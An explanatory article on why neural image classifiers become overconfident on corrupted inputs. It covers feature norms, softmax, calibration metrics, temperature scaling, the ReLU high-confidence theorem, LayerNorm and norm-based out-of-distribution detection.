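# Feature norms and overconfidence in neural classifiers on corrupted inputs, and cosine or normalised classifier heads as a remedy

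## What are feature norms, logits and confidence, and how is overconfidence measured?

A neural image classifier learns from labelled examples to sort pictures into classes. With each answer it outputs a probability, which users tend to read as the chance that the answer is right. On pictures damaged by sensor noise, fog or motion blur, that probability is often too high, because accuracy falls and the probability does not fall with it. One suspected cause is the feature norm, the length of an internal vector that the last layer uses to compute the probability. A longer vector can raise the probability, so researchers have tried last layers that ignore length, such as the cosine head, which compares only directions. The evidence is mixed on whether damage lengthens the vector and on whether ignoring the length helps.

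### From an image to a probability

CIFAR-10 is a collection of colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels in size, in ten classes that include dog, cat, horse and truck. A classifier for CIFAR-10 receives a photograph of a dog as a grid of pixel values, which it transforms through many layers. The layer just before the last one outputs a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, called the feature vector. This vector can be pictured as an arrow with a direction and a length. The feature norm is the length, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For example, a vector with the two entries 3 and 4 has a norm of 5.

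The last layer, or classifier head, turns the feature vector into one score per class. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of classifiers for satellite and aerial images, write the standard head as

$$\text{softmax}(Wz + b)$$

where $z$ is the feature vector, $W$ is a table of learned weights with one row per class, and $b$ holds one learned constant per class. To score "dog", the head multiplies each entry of $z$ by the matching entry in the dog row, adds up the products (a dot product) and then adds the dog constant. The result is the logit for dog. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and is not yet a probability.

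The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising the constant $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Suppose a classifier has only three classes, and the logits for dog, cat and horse are 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The classifier predicts "dog", and its confidence, meaning the probability of its top class, is 0.84. If all three logits doubled, the prediction would stay the same but the confidence would rise to about 0.98. Tian, Hsu and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition* that a longer feature vector has much the same effect.

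### Calibration and how to measure it

Nobody can check a confidence of 0.84 against a single photograph, which is either a dog or not. The check needs many predictions. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, among all predictions with confidence $p$, the share that is right equals $p$. Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, state the condition as

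$$P(Y = \hat{y} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

with $Y$ the true class and $\hat{y}$ the predicted one. A classifier is overconfident where its confidence exceeds the share of right answers, and underconfident where it falls short.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses this into one number. The evaluator sorts predictions into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps with each group weighted by its size. Here is an invented case with 100 predictions and two groups:

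| Group | Predictions | Mean confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 60 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Low confidence | 40 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The classifier is overconfident in the first group and slightly underconfident in the second, but the ECE does not show this difference. To show the direction of the error, Lehmann and colleagues also report a signed version, mean confidence minus accuracy over all predictions. Here it is 0.81 − 0.74 = +0.07, so the classifier is overconfident overall.

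ECE has known weaknesses. A useless classifier can have an ECE of zero. If ten classes are equally common and the classifier gives each a probability of 0.1 for every image, it is right a tenth of the time and perfectly calibrated. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) warn about such trivial solutions. Chakraborty and colleagues note that, because ECE weights groups by size, large errors at rarely used confidence levels can have little effect on the average. The value also depends on how the evaluator forms the groups. Lehmann and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into 15 equal intervals, while other authors put equal numbers of predictions into each group. Comparisons within one paper are therefore more reliable than comparisons across papers.

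The usual fix for miscalibration is temperature scaling, which Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 to work well on ordinary test data. After training, the developer divides all logits by a single number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. The developer chooses the $T$ that gives the true classes of held-out labelled images the highest average log probability. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. With $T = 2$, the logits 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence in "dog" drops from 0.84 to 0.63. Dividing by $T$ keeps the logits in the same order, so predictions and accuracy do not change.

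### Accuracy, calibration and detection

When testing a classifier on corrupted images, it is useful to separate three outcomes: how often the classifier is right, how well its confidence matches that rate, and how well a score such as confidence identifies inputs that the system should reject. Researchers often group all three under "robustness" or "reliability", although a classifier can do well on one and badly on another. Temperature scaling, for example, changes how well confidence matches accuracy but leaves accuracy itself unchanged.

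*CRS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of networks for medical images, measured how corruption affected both the networks' ability to rank the classes and their calibration. On a skin-lesion dataset, two of the networks, MedGemma and MedSigLIP, remained good at ranking while their ECE rose by 0.113 and 0.094. Across 43 comparisons, the declines in ranking and calibration had a correlation of only 0.63, so measuring ranking alone would have missed much of the damage to the probabilities.

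Detection has its own measures, the first of which is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen good input scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. For example, if four good images have confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and two bad ones have 0.85 and 0.3, the good image has the higher confidence in five of the eight possible good-bad pairs, so the AUROC is 0.625. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

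AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, whereas a deployed system uses only one. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% acceptance, is the share of bad inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of good inputs pass, so lower is better. If 95 of 100 good images score above 0.55, and 40 of 100 bad images do as well, the FPR95 is 40%.

Studies define "bad" differently. It can mean an image of a known class that the classifier gets wrong, or an image that belongs to no known class. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested both on 14 CIFAR-10 networks, with plain confidence as the score. The AUROC was 0.920 for telling right from wrong predictions on clean images, 0.890 for telling CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, and 0.853 for telling CIFAR-10 images from those in CIFAR-100, a similar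 collection with a hundred other classes.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every confidence would leave it unchanged but could make the ECE much worse. In another of Kalita and Singh's experiments, on 48 runs with networks whose feature layers stayed fixed, temperature scaling left the AUROC for detecting errors at 0.876. A lower ECE is therefore not evidence that a classifier's confidence scores have become better at distinguishing its errors from its correct predictions.

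### The corruption benchmarks

Most of the measurements on damaged images come from CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, three test sets that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2019. ImageNet-C is based on ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes. Each set contains ordinary test photographs that have been damaged by computer. The corruptions fall roughly into noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle), blur (such as defocus and motion blur), weather (fog, snow and frost) and digital faults such as JPEG compression and pixelation. Every corruption has five severity levels, with 5 the worst. The labels stay the same because the corruptions don't change which object is in the photograph.

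Averages over these sets are not fully standard, because papers use different numbers of corruption types. Ovadia and colleagues used 16, which gives 80 damaged versions of each test set. Kalita and Singh used 19, and *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) counts 15. The same severity level can also do different amounts of damage depending on the corruption. *Predicted Class Correction* tested methods that output a set of candidate classes for each image, with thresholds tuned on clean ImageNet photographs. At severity 5, the candidate set contained the true class for 75% of images under the brightness corruption and 5% under the contrast corruption.

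A corrupted input from a known class still has a correct label, whereas an input from an unknown class has none. Accuracy and ECE can therefore be measured on foggy pictures of dogs, and confidence should fall as far as accuracy does. A house number shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier belongs to none of the ten classes, so accuracy and ECE have no meaning there, and only how well such inputs are detected can be measured. Some authors call both kinds of input "out-of-distribution (OOD)". *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026), for example, labels corrupted ImageNet photographs OOD. Reserving the term for inputs of unknown classes avoids confusion, because a detector that rejected every foggy picture would look excellent at spotting shift while discarding many pictures that the classifier gets right.

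### What happens to confidence on corrupted images

Ovadia and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2019. They trained residual networks with 20 layers for CIFAR-10 and 50 layers for ImageNet, and ran them on all 80 damaged versions of the test images. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as severity rose. The researchers also compared several remedies, including ensembles, which average the probabilities of ten separately trained networks, and temperature scaling fitted on clean images. The table gives the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of ECE across the damaged versions.

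| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.057 / 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.057 / 0.102 / 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 / 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.031 / 0.072 / 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 / 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.022 / 0.032 / 0.053 |

Temperature scaling helped on these images but became less effective as the corruption grew. At the upper quartile on CIFAR-10, confidence and accuracy still differed by 0.18 on average. On a third task, predicting clicks on advertisements from scrambled data, it slightly worsened calibration, with a median ECE of 0.113 against 0.097 without it. It works less well on corrupted data because the developer picks one temperature to fit the relation between confidence and accuracy on clean data, and corruption changes that relation.

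Later CIFAR-10 networks were more accurate but had the same problem. Tian and colleagues report that a wide residual network's accuracy falls from 96.0% on clean images to 72.9% on corrupted ones, while its ECE rises from 0.023 to 0.153.

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three recent vision models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on clean photographs. They tested these models and three older designs on ImageNet and on 95 corrupted versions of it. On the clean photographs, ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, so its average confidence would be about 0.77 if it was underconfident throughout. As the corruption became more severe, the recent models' accuracy and ECE both fell.

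This partly benefits users, but Hekler and colleagues found that corruption still raised confidence relative to accuracy in the recent models, though by less. These models started out underconfident, and corruption removed that underconfidence. Temperature scaling on clean data removes it in advance. For EVA, scaling made the ECE 0.018 higher at severity 4 and 0.034 higher at severity 5 than it was without scaling. The initial underconfidence also seems to depend more on training than on design. When the researchers retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT on a skin-lesion dataset, ECE again rose with the error rate.

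Ziomek and colleagues report both patterns. Their ImageNet model is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Both rows show the ECE on clean images and at severity 5.

| Model and data | Plain, clean | Plain, severity 5 | Temperature-scaled, clean | Temperature-scaled, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-100 | 0.063 | 0.288 | 0.041 | 0.225 |
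| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.058 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.101 |

Temperature scaling reduces the residual network's large calibration error by about a fifth but more than triples the transformer's small one. These results are consistent with the transformer having been underconfident before scaling, but unsigned ECE can't confirm this because it doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence.

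Current models can still become overconfident on corrupted images. Lehmann and colleagues took 16 encoders (networks up to the feature vector), most of them pretrained, including a ConvNeXt trained with the recent DINOv3 method. They kept the encoders fixed and trained only a linear head on top, then added synthetic cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. Almost every model became overconfident, and increasingly so as severity rose. Under cloud at severity 3, mean accuracy dropped from 0.84 to 0.34. Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images per dataset, made almost no difference. At that severity, the ECE went from 0.400 to 0.403 for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for general-purpose ones. On heavily damaged images, rejecting the least confident tenth of the predictions also no longer raised the accuracy of the rest.

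Overconfidence also varies with the type of corruption. On CIFAR-10-C, Kalita and Singh found that it was largest under the four kinds of noise, where mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.38 on average.

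## How can a longer feature vector raise confidence without better evidence?

The scores in a standard classifier head depend on how closely the feature vector points towards each class and on how long the vector is. Only the direction determines which class scores highest. If noise made the vector longer without changing its direction, confidence would rise even though the image matched no class any better than before.

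### Splitting a logit into lengths and an angle

Each class's row of weights in the head has as many entries as the feature vector, so it is also an arrow in the same space, called a class vector here. The dot product of two vectors equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so the logit for class $k$ is

$$\ell_k = \|w_k\| \, \|z\| \cos\theta_k + b_k$$

where $\|w_k\|$ is the length of the class vector (the weight norm), $\|z\|$ is the feature norm, $\theta_k$ is the angle between the two vectors, and $b_k$ is the learned constant, or bias. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Tian and colleagues base their analysis of calibration on this formula, without the bias.

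Suppose a classifier has three classes, weight norms of 1 and no biases, and an image's feature vector has cosines of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 with the class vectors. The angles are about 60, 66 and 73 degrees, so the image does not closely match any class. The probabilities still depend heavily on the feature norm.

| Feature norm | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5, 2, 1.5 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 |
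| 20 | 10, 8, 6 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 |
| 50 | 25, 20, 15 | 0.99, 0.01, below 0.01 |

The angles are the same in every row. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and here the difference between the top two is 0.1 times the feature norm. Cosines of −0.3, −0.4 and −0.5 would give the same probabilities, although the vector would then point away from all three classes. A confidence of 0.99 therefore means that one class scored well above the others, but the image may still not resemble that class.

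### The feature norm as an inverse temperature

Without biases, each logit is the feature norm multiplied by a score $s_k = \|w_k\| \cos\theta_k$, so a norm of 20 has the same effect as temperature scaling these scores with $T = 1/20$. But the developer chooses one temperature for all images, while the feature norm can vary between images. If a developer sets $T = 2$ to correct overconfidence on clean photographs, doubling the length of an image's feature vector cancels the correction for that image.

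As with temperature scaling, the predicted class stays the same if the vector becomes longer without changing direction. The top class can only become more probable. The rate at which the log probability of the top class changes with the norm is

$$\frac{d \log p_{\text{top}}}{d\|z\|} = s_{\text{top}} - \sum_k p_k s_k$$

The sum is an average of the scores, weighted by the class probabilities. This average cannot exceed the largest score, so the rate is never negative. Confidence approaches 1 as the norm grows, unless two or more classes tie for the largest score.

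Biases can change which class wins when the feature vector is short, but they hardly matter when it is long. If the second class in the example had a bias of 0.3, it would win whenever the feature norm was below 3, and the first class would win above that.

*Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) reports that in trained networks, too, larger feature norms go together with larger logits and higher class probabilities. This correlation alone does not show that the extra confidence is unjustified, since clearer images might also have longer vectors.

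Overconfidence can occur even if noise does not lengthen the vector. Imagine a clean image with cosines of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which corruption changes to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. With a feature norm of 5 throughout, confidence falls from 0.94 to 0.51, which is a clear warning. With a norm of 50 throughout, it falls from almost exactly 1 to 0.99. In a hypothesis close to this second case, Tian and colleagues suggest that poor calibration on shifted data arises partly because the norm is large for all inputs and does not respond when the input becomes harder. This differs from the claim that noise inflates the norm, and it needs different evidence.

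### ReLU networks far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a large family of networks, scaling up the input is enough to push confidence arbitrarily close to 1. These networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, or the similar leaky ReLUs. The theorem covers such networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, average or max pooling, and a linear head.

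The theorem guarantees that, for almost any input $x$, multiplying every entry by a large enough positive number $\alpha$ raises the network's confidence above any chosen level below 1. The confidence tends to 1 as $\alpha$ grows without limit.

The proof starts from each ReLU being either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network computes one linear function plus a constant, $f(x) = Vx + a$. The finitely many on-off patterns divide the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides. These regions are convex, so a straight line between two points in a region stays inside it.

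Increasing $\alpha$ moves the input outwards along a straight ray from the origin. The ray cannot leave a convex region and come back to it later, and there are only finitely many regions, so it must eventually enter one that it never leaves. In that last region, the logit for class $k$ is

$$\ell_k = \alpha \,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for that class. The constants $a_k$ matter less and less as $\alpha$ grows. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ pulls ahead, its lead grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and softmax turns this lead into a confidence near 1.

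The theorem requires that no region's $V$ has two identical rows. Ties for first place can then occur only on a set of inputs with zero volume, which is why the theorem refers to "almost any" input. Hein and colleagues regard this requirement as a very weak one that a normally trained network would hardly ever violate unless its output were constant.

The feature vector in the last region is also a linear function of $\alpha$ plus a constant. As $\alpha$ increases, its norm grows without limit and its direction approaches a fixed one, so the theorem describes the three-class example taken to the limit. A fixed temperature $T$ cannot prevent high confidence, because dividing the logits by $T$ only increases the $\alpha$ needed to reach a given confidence.

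Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to inputs with a fixed range, such as pixel values, which are usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so its length as a vector cannot exceed about 55. A photograph that already contains one pure white pixel cannot be scaled up without leaving the range. Sensor noise also changes each pixel by a different random amount, so it does not move the image along a ray from the origin. The proof concerns only the last region the ray enters, and confidence may fall as well as rise before then.

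The researchers generated random noise images and multiplied each by the smallest factor that gave 99.9% confidence. Over 10,000 trials, the median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 28.1 for house numbers, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 9.9 for CIFAR-100. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range. After the researchers clipped those values to the valid range, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images still had a confidence above 95%. Extreme overconfidence is therefore possible on valid images too, but these images were unusual. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of uniformly random pixel values to the maximum.

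Noise images without such scaling had less effect. The CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.825 on smoothed noise, compared with 0.949 on real test photographs. For the digit network, the values were 0.463 and 0.991. A confidence of 0.825 is still far too high for an image that contains no object. These images were made from noise or from photographs with their pixels shuffled, so the results are weak evidence about how a network treats a grainy photograph of a recognisable dog.

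Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give low confidence on noise, including the highest-confidence variants they could find near each noise image. On CIFAR-10, this reduced mean confidence on noise to 0.100, the value for a guess among ten classes, with no loss of accuracy. Confidence on house numbers fell from 0.800 to 0.263, but on CIFAR-100 photographs it stayed at 0.764. The median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3. The training therefore moved the overconfident region further away but did not remove it, and the theorem implies that every ReLU network of this kind has such a region.

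### Why training lengthens feature vectors

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, which for one input is minus the log of the probability given to the true class. In the three-class example, the effect of a longer vector on this loss depends on the true class.

| Feature norm | Loss if the first class is true | Loss if the second class is true |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.68 | 1.18 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 2.14 |
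| 50 | 0.007 | 5.01 |

Once the classifier gets an example right, it can lower the loss further by scaling up the logits, without improving any angle. Scaling up raises the loss only on examples it gets wrong. Late in training, the training set may contain almost no such examples, although the test set will contain some.

In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017), Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues analysed a linear classifier with fixed inputs that it can separate perfectly. No finite set of weights minimises the cross-entropy in this case, because scaling up weights that separate the classes always lowers the loss. Under gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, the weight norm grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. The direction of the weights converges very slowly to the separator with the widest margin between the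 classes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general theory of deep learning, also describes late training as growth in the norm combined with a slow rotation.

The researchers also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 epochs (passes through the training set). The validation columns are for images they kept out of training.

| Epochs | Weight norm of last layer | Training error | Validation error | Validation loss |
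|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

The network became more accurate on validation images while its cross-entropy on them more than doubled. Soudry and colleagues attribute the increase to the images it still misclassified, whose loss grows with the norm. This pattern is what one would expect if the network became more confident in its remaining mistakes, though validation loss is not the same as calibration error.

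These measurements are of the last layer's weights, not the feature vectors. Since a logit contains the product of the weight norm and the feature norm, lengthening either vector has the same effect on confidence. The theorem assumes that the inputs to the linear classifier are fixed, but a deep network also learns its features, so the theorem does not determine how much of the growth occurs in the features and how much in the weights.

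Tian and colleagues observed that calibration worsened during the part of training in which the feature norm rose and the angles changed slowly. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) states that cross-entropy forces the feature vector to become large. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) recount in *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* that earlier work on a method called LogitNorm showed that the vector of logits can keep growing even after the network classifies most training examples correctly. This growth is only indirect evidence of longer features, because the length of the logit vector also depends on the head's weights.

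Training can also create overconfidence by pushing the direction of the vector too far, Liu and colleagues argue. Fixing the vector's length would not remove this problem. Their example is a picture of a human body with a horse's head, labelled "horse". People might reasonably divide their belief about equally between horse and human, but training aligns the output with the label, and the network ends up 95% confident in "horse".

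### What weight decay restrains

Weight decay is the usual way to keep weights small. It adds a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so longer class vectors are penalised more. The vectors stop growing when further growth would no longer reduce the cross-entropy by more than it increases the penalty. The CIFAR-10 network in the table above was trained without weight decay.

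If the penalty applies only to the head, however, training can avoid it. Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neural Collapse by Design* that shrinking the head and enlarging the features by the same factor leaves the logits unchanged. For example, halving every class vector and doubling every feature vector cuts the penalty on the head to a quarter without changing any prediction or its confidence. Tian and colleagues similarly argue that if weight decay keeps the class vectors short, the network can reach high confidence only through a large feature norm, because a cosine cannot exceed 1.

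Developers often apply weight decay to the earlier layers as well, which also penalises long features. But the added penalty can be small, because each layer multiplies the effect of the one before. In a plain ReLU network with ten layers before the head and no biases, increasing all the weights in those layers by about 7% doubles the length of the feature vector but raises the penalty on those layers by only about 15%. According to Koromilas and colleagues, properly preventing this requires simultaneous penalties on weights, features and biases, which are difficult to tune together.

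Weight decay reduces overconfidence, so Hein and colleagues used it in all their networks, including the ordinary ones. Those networks still had a mean confidence of up to 82.5% on noise and reached 99.9% on scaled inputs. Penalising the weights during training does not limit the feature norm of any particular image the network is given later.

### Layer normalisation before the head

In some networks, layer normalisation (LayerNorm) leaves the feature norm little room to vary. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, then divides by their standard deviation. It turns (2, 4, 6, 8) into approximately (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34), which has a norm of 2. The vector (20, 40, 60, 80) is ten times as long but gives the same result.

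After this step, the squared entries have an average of 1. A vector with $d$ entries therefore has a norm of $\sqrt{d}$, or about 27.7 for 768 entries. Most networks then adjust the result with learned numbers. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, write the complete operation as

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - m(x)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(x) + \epsilon}} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

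where $m(x)$ is the mean of the entries, $\text{Var}(x)$ is their variance, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The gain $\gamma$ multiplies each entry by its own learned factor (the symbol $\odot$ means entry by entry), and the offset $\beta$ adds a learned number to each. Both are the same for every image.

The gain and offset let the norm vary again, within limits. The norm is at most $\sqrt{d}$ times the largest absolute gain, plus the length of the offset. With $d = 768$ entries, gains between 0.5 and 2 and no offset, it lies between about 14 and 55 for practically every image. Within that range, it is larger when the large entries of the vector coincide with the large gains.

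Whether this applies to a given classifier depends on the last step before its head.

| Architecture | Last step before the head | Feature norm |
|---|---|---|
| Residual network (ResNet) | Average over image positions | Free to vary |
| Standard vision transformer | LayerNorm on a summary vector (the class token) | Fixed, apart from gain and offset |
| ConvNeXt | Average over image positions, then LayerNorm | Fixed, apart from gain and offset |
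| Swin transformer | LayerNorm at each position, then average | Limited, but not fixed |
| GPT-2 and similar language models | LayerNorm on the vector at each text position | Fixed, apart from gain and offset |

The Swin transformer, a vision transformer that processes images in local windows, normalises its feature vectors before averaging them. The norm of the average can still differ between images, because the average of vectors with equal lengths is shorter when they point in different directions.

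*GEODE* (2026) uses feature norms to detect OOD inputs. In its vision transformers, the final LayerNorm made the norm roughly constant across all inputs, which removed the variation the method needs. During training, GEODE therefore took the features from before that layer, although the head still received the normalised version.

The norm is not this constant in every transformer. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) examined the vectors just before the logits in a range of ImageNet models. The norms varied strongly, both between and within classes, in a Swin transformer (SwinV2) and in DeiT3, a vision transformer with a different training recipe. In another vision transformer, they varied about as little as the norms of normally distributed features would. The variation could come from averaging after LayerNorm in SwinV2 and from unequal LayerNorm gains in DeiT3. A LayerNorm therefore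 does not rule out an effect of the norm, so it is worth measuring the vector that actually enters the head.

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) gives theoretical support for the idea that LayerNorm limits extreme outputs. It studies infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to predict a number by minimising squared error. Without LayerNorm, some training sets make predictions grow without limit far from the data. With one LayerNorm anywhere in the network, the expected prediction stays bounded for every training set. In small experiments with ReLU networks on one-dimensional data, predictions outside the training range continued in a straight line without LayerNorm and levelled off with it.

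The guarantee depends on how training proceeds. The researchers also proved that, even with LayerNorm, some weights fit the training data as well as possible yet allow arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere. The theorem concerns squared error, so it does not directly cover classifiers trained with cross-entropy.

If a classifier has a LayerNorm directly before the head, its feature norm has a maximum once training has fixed the weights. The logits are therefore bounded too, and scaling up the input can't push confidence all the way to 1. But the maximum can still be too high to prevent overconfidence. In the three-class example, a feature norm of 27.7 already gives a poor match a confidence of 0.94. LayerNorm makes the feature vectors similar in length, but that length can be too large, just as the scale of a cosine head can be.

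Length can also affect confidence indirectly, through the vector that enters the LayerNorm. Stolfo and colleagues found a small set of units in several language model families, including GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA2, that lengthen this vector in directions to which the output layer barely responds. LayerNorm then divides the whole vector by a larger number, so all logits shrink and the model becomes less confident, while the predicted word rarely changes. For example, if half of the squared length after normalisation lies in such directions, the logits are smaller by a factor of about 1.4 than they would be if none did.

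Noise could act similarly in a vision transformer by moving the feature vector towards directions that have little or no effect on the head's output, but these experiments on text do not test that. The residual networks in many of the CIFAR-10-C experiments have no LayerNorm before the head, so noise can raise or lower the feature norm itself.

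## Do noise and distribution shift make feature vectors longer or shorter?

Feature vectors can grow, shrink or keep their length when images are damaged or unfamiliar. Inputs from unknown classes usually produce shorter vectors than inputs from known ones. For damaged pictures of known classes, noise left the average norm almost unchanged in one residual network and shortened the internal vectors of others. It lengthened them in a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. Noise can therefore increase the norm, but the measurements do not support this as a general rule. Overconfidence can also occur without an increase, because a vector that stays long while accuracy falls has much the same effect.

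### Large activations on unfamiliar images

The claim that image damage lengthens the feature vector appears in recent work on evidential classifiers, which output an amount of evidence for each class. Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, found that these classifiers were worse at detecting unknown inputs when the known classes were blood cells rather than CIFAR-10 objects. They suspected that medical images have larger feature norms. To check, they passed one CIFAR-10 photograph, one microscope image of a blood cell and one of bowel tissue through a ResNet-18, and plotted the distribution of the 512 entries in each feature vector. The photograph's entries lay in a narrow range, whereas both medical images had a longer tail of large entries.

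Tang and colleagues infer that differences in staining and faults in image acquisition overstimulate the network's filters. This is partly why they designed a classifier whose evidence does not depend on the feature norm. But the three images come from different datasets and show different things, so staining is only one of many possible causes. The researchers add that tissue has a more complex structure than everyday objects, which could produce large entries without any damage. A test of the inference would compare many cells, each with and without artefacts. If each dataset had its own network, the comparison between the three images would be even weaker, because a network can double its feature vectors and halve its class vectors without changing any logit.

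Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and gave it photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of species images, choosing plants that are not among the ImageNet classes. They averaged each entry of the feature vector over each set of images. The averages were nearly the same for every entry on ImageNet photographs, but on the plants they varied widely and some were very high. Images of scenes, textures and pure Gaussian noise gave a similar pattern.

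The researchers then tested whether these large entries affect the network's output. They replaced every feature entry above a ceiling with the ceiling value and passed the clipped vector to the unchanged head. To detect unknown inputs, they used the energy score, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all logits, which is higher when the logits are larger. The table shows the results for different ceilings, each set at a percentile of the entries on ImageNet photographs. FPR95 and AUROC are averages over four collections of unknown classes.

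| Ceiling | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4% | 0.862 | 75.1% |
| 99th percentile | 44.6% | 0.905 | 75.1% |
| 90th percentile | 31.4% | 0.930 | 73.8% |
| 65th percentile | 74.6% | 0.741 | 67.1% |

Clipping at the 90th percentile reduced FPR95 from 55.7% to 20.4% on the plants alone. Clipping helped less when the score was softmax confidence, reducing average FPR95 from 67.0% to 58.3% for the ImageNet network and from 56.7% to 53.8% for a CIFAR-10 network.

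This is good evidence that large entries push up the scores of unknown inputs, because the researchers changed only those entries. It does not show that the whole vectors are longer. For example, an unknown image with the feature vector (3, 1, 0, 0) has a norm of 3.2, and a known image with (2, 2, 2, 2) has a norm of 4, so the unknown image has the shorter vector despite its large entry. Clipping entries at 2 reduces the unknown image's norm to 2.2 and leaves the known image's vector unchanged, which makes the two easier to separate. Clipping also changes the direction of the unknown image's vector, so some of the improvement may come from the angles.

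### A norm that hardly changes under noise

Tian and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet on CIFAR-100 and repeatedly tested it during training on validation images, both clean and with added Gaussian noise. The average feature norms of the clean and noisy images stayed close throughout, but the noisy images' average cosine similarity to the class vectors fell further below that of the clean images as training went on. The network was also less accurate on the noisy images and had a higher ECE.

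Calibration worsened while the norm grew. The researchers also found that the norm and ECE were positively correlated over training across four ResNets and three corruptions (shot noise, Gaussian noise and defocus blur).

The correlation is weak evidence that the norm caused the miscalibration, since training also changes the class vectors and the number of training errors. Comparing clean and noisy images at the same stage of training is more informative, because the network is the same for both. This comparison contradicts the idea that Gaussian noise increases the average norm in this network, although the norm could still have risen for some images and fallen for others.

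Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, also found that noise changes the direction of features. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the cosine between the features of clean images and those of the same images with Gaussian noise fell as severity increased from 1 to 5. Cosine ignores length, so this result doesn't show whether the feature vectors became longer, became shorter or stayed the same length.

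### Shorter vectors for unknown classes

The feature norm changes more when an image belongs to none of the training classes. Tian and colleagues used the feature norm of an unmodified ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10, to separate CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers in the SVHN dataset. The AUROC was 0.905, so a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image had a longer feature vector than a randomly chosen house number about nine times out of ten. Cosine similarity did slightly better, at 0.939. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 0.794 for the norm and 0.823 for cosine similarity.

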